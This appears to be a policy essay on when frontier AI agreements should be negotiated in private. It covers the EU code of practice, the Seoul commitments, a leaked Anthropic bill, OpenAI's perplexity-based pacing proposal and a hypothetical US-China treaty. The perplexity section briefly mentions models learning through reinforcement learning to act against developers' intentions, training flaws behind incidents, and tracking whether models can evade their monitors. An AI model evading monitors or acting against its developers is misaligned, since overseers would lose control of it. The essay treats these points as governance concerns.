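Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl investigated the drafting using interviews and lobby papers. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The two groups also complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest in the drafting and said the Commission had failed to respond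 to their concerns (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected that the Commission had given a small number of leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. When they wrote this on 30 June, the public had not seen a new draft for more than three months, the longest gap in the process.

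The Commission described the drafting as inclusive and transparent. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs openly listed provider workshops among the places they would collect feedback, and wrote that earlier feedback had led to "substantial changes". They regarded this as ordinary consultation.

The drafts don't settle who is right. Industry lobbyists had opposed compulsory outside testing, but it survived. The list of risks became weaker between two public drafts and somewhat stronger in the last stage, when outsiders could see least. We would expect the opposite if the companies had used the final months to weaken everything. But two duties are a small sample, and the companies may have got what they wanted elsewhere.

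The US government had also written to the Commission to object to the code. If the drafters softened a clause, they may have been responding to the US government, to the companies' arguments or to both. Outsiders would need detailed minutes of the workshops to know who got a clause changed, because the published drafts show only when it changed.

### Who signed, and what refusing costs

A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* reports that several leading companies signed the code, with some "notable exceptions". By August 2025 the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

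Meta still had to comply with the EU AI Act after refusing to sign the code. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way and may face closer scrutiny from regulators. Companies therefore had a fairly poor alternative to signing, which probably did more to keep strict requirements in the code than publishing the drafts did.

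In the code's first year, the Commission treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December it had held that power for only four months, too short a time to judge how strictly the Commission will use it.

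The public may learn less about how companies apply the code than it did about its drafting. Companies send full safety reports to the AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps assess or reduce a systemic risk. Prat's argument about transparency favors the reverse, because it supports keeping negotiators' actions private only if people can see the consequences.

### Promises made at summits

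Governments and companies produced an earlier agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, without public drafts. Britain and South Korea announced it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies had accepted it, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI. Four more joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

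This was less strict than it sounds, because each company chose its own thresholds. Suppose one company decides that a model is intolerable if it would help a biology student make a weapon, and another decides that a model is intolerable only if it could design a new weapon without help. A model between these limits would be forbidden at the first company and allowed at the second, and both would be keeping their word. The companies also promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and nobody had the job of checking whether they kept their promises.

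Companies were best at keeping their most precise promise, which was to publish a framework. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had joined. xAI's was only a draft, and the company then missed its own deadline for finishing it.

The vaguer promises led to more disputes. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report. Sixty British politicians later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitment to transparency, but Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models unless it could first show that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping would do little good if less careful rivals carried on.

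The Seoul text is much less precise than the EU code, but we can't attribute this to secrecy alone. A company that turned down the Seoul commitments risked only bad publicity, and the organisers wanted signatures from several continents. The code also took ten months to draft and had a law behind it.

*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes the code as the first major effort of its kind in the world. The code's drafters could draw on the frameworks that companies had written after Seoul. A vague agreement can therefore be useful if later negotiators can make it precise.

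The White House followed the Seoul approach in 2026. On 29 September, President Trump published an accord of voluntary safety commitments, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the EU code.

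### A bill that leaked

Companies can also write a first draft themselves. In autumn 2026 Anthropic drafted a federal AI safety bill based on its policy proposals and shared it with a few congressional offices. A version leaked to the press in October. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, said policymakers had wanted to know what its ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would eventually like in law.

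Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it is asking for. He thought the terms were bad and feared that later versions would stay close to the draft. Large banks gained a similar advantage in Basel II, when the Committee had planned around their models before most outsiders could comment. The leak let critics object while Anthropic's draft was still a proposal.

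It is normal for legislators to ask companies how a rule might work, and Anthropic's engineers know things about frontier models that congressional staff don't. But if the draft had stayed private and a member of Congress had introduced a similar bill, readers might not have known which clauses a developer had written.

### OpenAI's proposed speed limit

By the autumn of 2026, companies were also proposing rules for each other. On 12 September, the four biggest AI developers all endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They still needed a way to measure the pace of development.

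On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. If better training cuts this to 2, the model has become much better at predicting text. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Lower values are better for both measures.

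Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. He admitted that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

Eight days later Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure for their proposed limits on AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

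### What the open argument exposed

Other people quickly found problems with the measure. On 30 November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. On OpenAI's graph, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity would have registered little progress while AI improved enormously.

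Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures and, if it disagreed with the measure, to explain why. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, did both on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures but gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone.

The first was that loss doesn't track what a finished model can do. He compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of an index combining many ability tests. The table uses the figures from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

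| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit, but o3, which was more capable, would not have.

Kaplan also warned that a company could cheat by changing its training so that the reported loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, which would cost the company almost nothing (凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), in Chinese). His last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach a model to act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its training tasks contributed to recent incidents.

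Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so Anthropic's curve and OpenAI's can only be compared by shape. A "common limit" of 0.89 would therefore mean something different at each company. Before setting one, developers would need to test their models on the same text, and somebody would have to keep that text secret so that nobody could train on it.

Kaplan also suggested tracking what the finished model can do, whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wanted independent auditors inside the companies, because outsiders can't test models that a company uses only internally.

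In less than two weeks, public argument had exposed serious flaws in the proposed measure and produced a more complete alternative. Anthropic might have a commercial reason to oppose a limit on pretraining, but readers don't have to trust its motives on the first objection, because Kaplan relied mostly on OpenAI's own numbers. He could have made the same points to OpenAI in private talks, but Mowshowitz and others couldn't have joined in.

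Measurement was a good subject for open argument, though, because nobody had to give anything up. Neither company named a number it would accept or offered to delay a particular model in return for a rival's delay. Bargaining over those terms would give companies reasons to posture that a debate about measurement mostly avoids.

### Why rivals can't simply meet in private

Competition law makes that bargaining risky. The Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If AI developers agree to delay releasing better models, their customers lose out, much as they would if a cartel agreed to produce less.

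Good intentions are not a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful and said that argument belonged in Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

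Courts also have reason to be suspicious when rivals cooperate, even on something that looks like a public good. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing the controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Members of a joint AI safety programme could also use it to delay safeguards, for example by agreeing that none of them would pay for an expensive one until all of them did.

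It is hard to tell caution from collusion by looking at what companies do. If three developers each delay a model by six months, they may prevent an accident, but they also spare themselves six months of expensive competition.

Companies still have some room to cooperate. Each can decide on its own to slow down, even if it expects others to follow, because similar behaviour doesn't prove an agreement. They can also lobby the government together for a rule that binds them all. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits individually, perhaps partly to stay within the law.

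Companies that discuss pace in public can still face antitrust claims. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the four consumers who sued in September over the alleged slowdown built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The complaint quotes Amodei, who had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman, who had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. If executives conclude that every public remark about pace might be used against them, they may say less, and outsiders would lose the kind of argument that exposed the flaws in perplexity.

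People disagree about whether Congress or the regulators should make more room for safety talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate hosted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, contributors considered whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation or whether companies need clearer guidance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

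Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, and the department normally publishes the request and its answer. This would let AI developers work out a narrow agreement in private, then expose its terms to criticism before acting on it. But the department's answer doesn't stop customers from suing. Congress could prevent those lawsuits by passing an antitrust exemption, but that would also remove one of the companies' main reasons for limiting their private talks to safety.

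## Which parts of a frontier AI agreement should be negotiated in private?

Competition law limits what AI companies can settle in private, but two governments are free to decide for each clause whether to keep it secret or publish it. An official may have several reasons to favour an AI company when deciding which models need safeguards, but no obvious reason to do so when deciding which office answers a warning line.

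### Five tests for a clause

The theory and the historical cases suggest five questions to ask about each clause.

- **Bias:** How likely are the negotiators to put somebody else's interests before their public's? By Stasavage's threshold, a public that is less than two-thirds sure of their loyalty should always insist on watching.
- **Private knowledge:** What do the negotiators know that they can't tell the public? If the answer is nothing, privacy protects nothing useful.
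- **Audience:** Would people watching the talks reward a stance even if it led to a worse deal?
- **Outsiders:** Who would pay for the clause without having anyone in the room?
- **Danger:** Would publishing the clause, or the facts behind it, help somebody to cheat or do harm?

It is hard to judge how the public would respond to open AI talks. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast and only 8% said too slow. Such a public might reward a negotiator for demanding limits. But a month earlier, according to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Bessent said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Voters can want limits and still doubt that China would keep to them. Open talks might therefore push American officials to demand strict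 limits on Chinese models and refuse inspections at home.

Danger is the only one of these that can justify never publishing a finished clause. The others affect how early people should see it.

Deciding separately whether to negotiate each clause in private creates a problem, because negotiators trade concessions on one clause for concessions on another. China might accept more inspections in return for a higher capability threshold, and either concession by itself would look like a defeat for the side that made it. Governments should therefore keep their offers on all the traded clauses private. They can still publish more about some clauses than others before the bargaining starts and after it ends.

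### An invented agreement with five clauses

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating an agreement with these terms:

1. Each government warns the other within 12 hours of a serious AI incident.
2. A model above a set capability threshold must have certain safeguards before anyone uses it.
3. Officials test those models for abilities that would help someone make weapons.
4. Each country's inspectors may visit the other's large data centres.
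5. A government that breaks the rules faces consequences set out in advance.

The table gives a rough judgment of each clause on the five tests.

| | Bias | Private knowledge | Audience | Cost to outsiders | Danger of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert channel | Low | Some | Weak | Low | Only in the alerts themselves |
| Capability threshold | High | Some | Moderate | High | Low |
| Weapons tests | Moderate | A lot | Weak | Moderate | Very high |
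| Inspections | Moderate | A lot | Strong | Moderate | High for small sites |
| Consequences for breach | Moderate | Some | Strong | High | High for the evidence, low for the rules |

#### The alert channel

The governments should keep the contents of each alert private, because an alert may describe an unfixed flaw. When they sign, they should publish the rules that their September announcements left out, such as what counts as an incident. They could also publish once a year how often they tested the line.

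Publicity seems to do little harm to a clause on incident alerts. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the American offer before Beijing had said whether it would accept, and the two governments still agreed on a channel within a week. According to Stanciuc, the talks left out chip export controls, so the offer wasn't part of a larger trade, which may have helped.

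One objection is that a hostile government would learn from a published definition how large an incident it could cause without having to report it. The two sides could publish the categories of incident and keep the exact cut-offs secret.

#### The capability threshold

This clause needs the most openness. It decides which companies have to pay for safeguards, and officials rely on those same companies for evidence about their models. Negotiators could also choose a measure that covers only one country's models, as Japan's special category covered only American beef.

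Choosing what to measure is difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that governments would ideally ban dangerous development itself, but it uses large training runs as a stand-in because people understand the dangers too poorly to do so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, take the same approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their complete draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10²². They call these limits guesses. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the higher limit by mid-2025.

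Before bargaining starts, the governments should publish the measures they are considering and the number of existing models in each country that each option would cover. Outsiders could then look for flaws, as they did with OpenAI's perplexity proposal. The governments could then settle the numerical limit in private and publish it, with reasons, before anyone approves the agreement. The limit couldn't stay secret anyway, because companies need to know it to comply.

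The main argument against consulting the public is that the companies with the most at stake would lobby hardest, as American banks did over Basel III. Developers might also rush to train large models before the limit took effect. The governments could discourage this by applying the limit to every training run that began after the consultation opened.

#### Tests for weapons-related abilities

Governments should keep the questions they use to test AI models, and the detailed results, secret, mainly because a question that tests whether a model can help spread a disease may teach somebody how to do it. Developers could also train their models on published questions. Before the agreement is approved, governments should publish which abilities they will test, who will run the tests, what counts as failing and what happens to a model that fails.

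Bessent expects the two governments to exchange testing methods, but they may not want to show each other their best tests, because a good test question about weapons reveals what a country's weapons experts know. They could exchange only general methods and each test its own country's models, but then each would have to trust the other's results.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an international technical body would run the tests itself. It could give governments a summary, and its director could share the details with them or the public if he thought this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

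If the test questions are secret, outsiders can't tell a hard test from an easy one. Scientists with security clearance who work for neither the governments nor the companies could check the questions. But if they thought a test was too easy, they couldn't show the public why.

#### Inspection of data centres

Inspectors can learn things that a country wants to hide even if the agreement was negotiated in private, so the inspection clause needs its own rules about what they may see and pass on. The START I nuclear treaty of 1991 offers a model. Its main text was public, but the two sides exchanged the coordinates and layouts of their weapons sites under an accompanying classified agreement.

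How much a government should hide about a data centre depends on the centre's size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find sites using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI located the buildings housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced the owners of 78%. Hiding the largest sites therefore protects very little. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that rival governments start telling each other where their major data centres are, partly to prepare for a later inspection agreement.

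*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could protect trade secrets by checking only a random sample of chips or racks for tampering. If a company had tampered with 2% of its racks, inspectors who opened 50 at random would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of them. The governments could publish the number 50, so that outsiders could judge how good the check was, and keep secret which racks would be opened.

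Publishing the procedure before approval would also expose mistakes. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a short-notice inspection needs the consent of every member of an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own site. Any reader can find this weakness because the draft is public. In closed talks, two governments that both disliked inspections might choose to leave it in.

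Publishing too much is risky. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that even academic work on verification could serve as a guide for evaders. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that aren't yet good enough for governments to rely on. A full account of these gaps would help a cheater, but hiding them would lead legislators to overestimate how well the treaty they were approving could be verified. Experts with security clearances could give legislators an overall judgment and keep the details secret.

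#### Consequences for breach

Scher and colleagues' draft permits "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, even in countries that never joined. A government that took such action would have to publish a statement explaining the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. People should see the rules for these actions before the agreement is approved, because the actions could affect countries that had no say in the rules.

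The first stage of an accusation is better kept private. A leader who had accused a rival in public would find it harder to accept an innocent explanation, and publishing the evidence might reveal how her spies had obtained it. The draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and it allows the technical body to hold closed sessions.

But both governments may want the agreement to look successful, so they could also use this privacy to hide a breach. A fixed deadline for publishing each finding, say 90 days, would make that harder. The governments could still withhold the evidence.

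Proposals also differ on how much notice a country must give before leaving an agreement. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, while Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. A longer notice period protects the countries that stay, but it delays a member that sees an outsider catching up and needs to respond. Both concerns are legitimate, so negotiators should publish their reasons for the period they choose.

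Finke also surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. A fixed expiry date would be simple, but companies would know exactly when to lobby against renewal.

### Four ways to run the talks

Recent proposals for AI treaties describe in detail what inspectors should check but include much less about who should see the drafts. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the technical measures in eight proposals and deliberately excluded institutions and disputes over sovereignty. Scher and colleagues write only that the parties should draft the agreement through negotiation, with expert review. They also think a real treaty might leave its numbers to annexes that governments would finish later. A legislature could then read and approve the treaty before governments had decided how strict it would be.

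The negotiators of the hypothetical agreement could choose among four designs. The comparison draws on the earlier cases, but nobody has tested these designs against each other.

| | Closed until signature | Published mandate, private bargaining, full text before approval | Open drafting | Private core with cleared outside observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | Easiest to sign, harder to ratify | Slightly harder to sign, easier to ratify | Hard between rivals | Easy to sign if the observers don't leak |
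| Depth | Allows large trades and hidden exemptions | Allows large trades; readers can find exemptions before the vote | Few exemptions, but major powers may stay away | Allows large trades; observers can challenge exemptions early |
| Precision and checkability | Only the negotiators test the wording | Outsiders test the wording, though late | Many people test the wording, except in secret annexes | Experts can test the secret annexes too |
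| Distribution of gains | Favours those in the room | Losers can object before approval | Losers can object early if they have the staff | Depends on who the observers are |
| Durability | Weak if opponents feel cheated | Better, because critics had a hearing | Good among countries that join | Weak if people distrust the observers |

Keeping talks closed until the agreement is signed works for a simple promise that both sides can check themselves, such as Kennedy's promise to remove missiles from Turkey. The alert channel is almost that simple, but the threshold isn't.

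Open drafting would work for deciding how to measure AI capability, but not for exchanging offers. Negotiators would probably do that over private meals instead, as EU ministers did.

A published mandate followed by private bargaining, which is close to the Cato Institute's plan for trade talks, fits the invented agreement best. The two governments could trade concessions on inspections for concessions on the threshold, and legislators would still have time to notice a clause that let each country veto inspections of itself. Legislators would need at least a couple of months with the complete text, including any annex that sets a number, and the power to send a clause back for renegotiation. The European Parliament had no such power over ACTA and rejected the whole treaty.

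The mandate has to be specific enough to constrain the negotiator. But if it includes a public promise to cover at least 65% of data centres, the negotiator loses public support by accepting 60%. A safer mandate would list the questions that the agreement must settle, such as who may refuse an inspection and on what grounds.

Governments could add cleared observers to the talks on the weapons tests and the inspection annexes, which they can't publish in full. Each government would choose its own observers, who would see only what its delegation saw, so neither side would have to trust the other's observers. This would probably restrain Washington more than Beijing, because a Chinese observer would find it much harder to object in public.

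### How the safeguards can fail

**Meeting logs** record who met the negotiators, when, and on what subject. They could show that officials had met one AI company 12 times and its critics once. But an official can leave out a phone call or a dinner. The Basel Committee's chairman agreed at a social occasion to start confidential talks with the banks' lobby, an agreement few logs would have recorded. Even with a complete log, readers couldn't tell whether frequent meetings were a sign of capture or the company simply had more to explain.

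**Publishing records after a delay** lets historians and journalists check who asked for each change. The Federal Reserve waits five years to release its meeting transcripts. In that time, companies would have replaced every model an AI agreement first covered. The governments could instead release the record of each clause when they revise it, which follows Prat's advice to reveal negotiators' actions after the consequences are visible. Negotiators who expect publication may take bland notes, or none. A government can also postpone the release, especially if the other side refuses to let it publish their exchanges.

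Negotiators who have to **publish their reasons** must explain a change in terms that others can examine, as Barr did when he weakened the American bank rules. An official can still give a respectable reason for a change she made to please a company, so the safeguard works only if she has to cite evidence that somebody outside the government can see. In talks about frontier AI, she could often say that the evidence is classified.

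**Equal access for critics** means that campaign groups and small companies read the same drafts as the leading developers, on the same day and under the same rules. Confidentiality still hurts these critics more. Company lobbyists already do most of their work in private, but a campaign group loses most of its influence if it can't tell its supporters what it has read. Governments can also pick critics who rarely object. And a group with two employees can't study a long technical annex as closely as a company with 50 lawyers.

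### If the draft leaks

Every extra reader makes a leak more likely. If each person with access has a 1% chance of leaking during the talks, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 readers and 63% with 100. Equal access adds readers, so the governments have to decide for each annex whether they need equal access more than secrecy.

Leaks do most damage when they reveal what a government conceded but not what it got in return. Publishing the negotiating mandate makes a leak less surprising, because people already know what their government is seeking. The two sides could also agree in advance to publish the whole draft if part of it leaks. The governments negotiating the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) published an official draft a month after one leaked. But such a rule would give anyone who wanted to end the private talks a strong reason to leak.

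### If the technology outruns the text

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if talks took two years, a threshold chosen on the first day would be nine times too high by the last. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change a limit immediately when waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Nobody could hold a public consultation that quickly, so the public would have to rely on reasons published afterwards.

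The governments could instead agree on a formula, such as cutting the limit to a third each year unless both decide otherwise. Legislators could debate it once, in public, and later cuts would need no new bargain. But progress isn't steady, so the emergency power would still be necessary. Scher and colleagues point to one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, that by itself produced roughly two years' worth of improvement.

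The time available for an agreement may also be short. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier development and watch each other for cheating. Because their computing power keeps growing during the pause, a cheater needs less and less time to catch up. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader, but one that cheated after two years would need less than six. The agreement in this example is worth keeping for both sides only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, still far short of the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement.

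In Gan's model, doubling the resources needed for monitoring makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. The numbers are illustrative, and they count only those resources, not the secrets that monitoring exposes. If a government feared that inspections would reveal a great deal to its rival, monitoring would be a much greater burden than the model assumes. Strict confidentiality for inspectors' findings could then decide whether a pause was possible at all, however the governments had negotiated it.

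### If a country has no seat

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that some treaty proposals favour starting with two countries because that may be more feasible in the short term. Other countries would then have to accept what those two decide. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China choose which other members may join a debate, and amendments take effect once those two agree. Other members can make recommendations, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them. Countries that don't join lose access to AI chips.

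Taiwan is the hardest case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its political status is delicate. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it already does for nuclear inspections. Taiwan would then have to enforce controls on its most important industry without having helped write them.

Publishing the text before approval would tell these countries what the agreement says, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to consider their objections. The United States and China could promise a written answer to every government that objects, and invite countries that make chips or host large data centres to the talks on inspections and breach. As in trade disputes, including them would probably make a deal harder to reach but fairer to countries outside it. The alert channel doesn't need these countries' help, so the two governments could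 finish it first, on their own.
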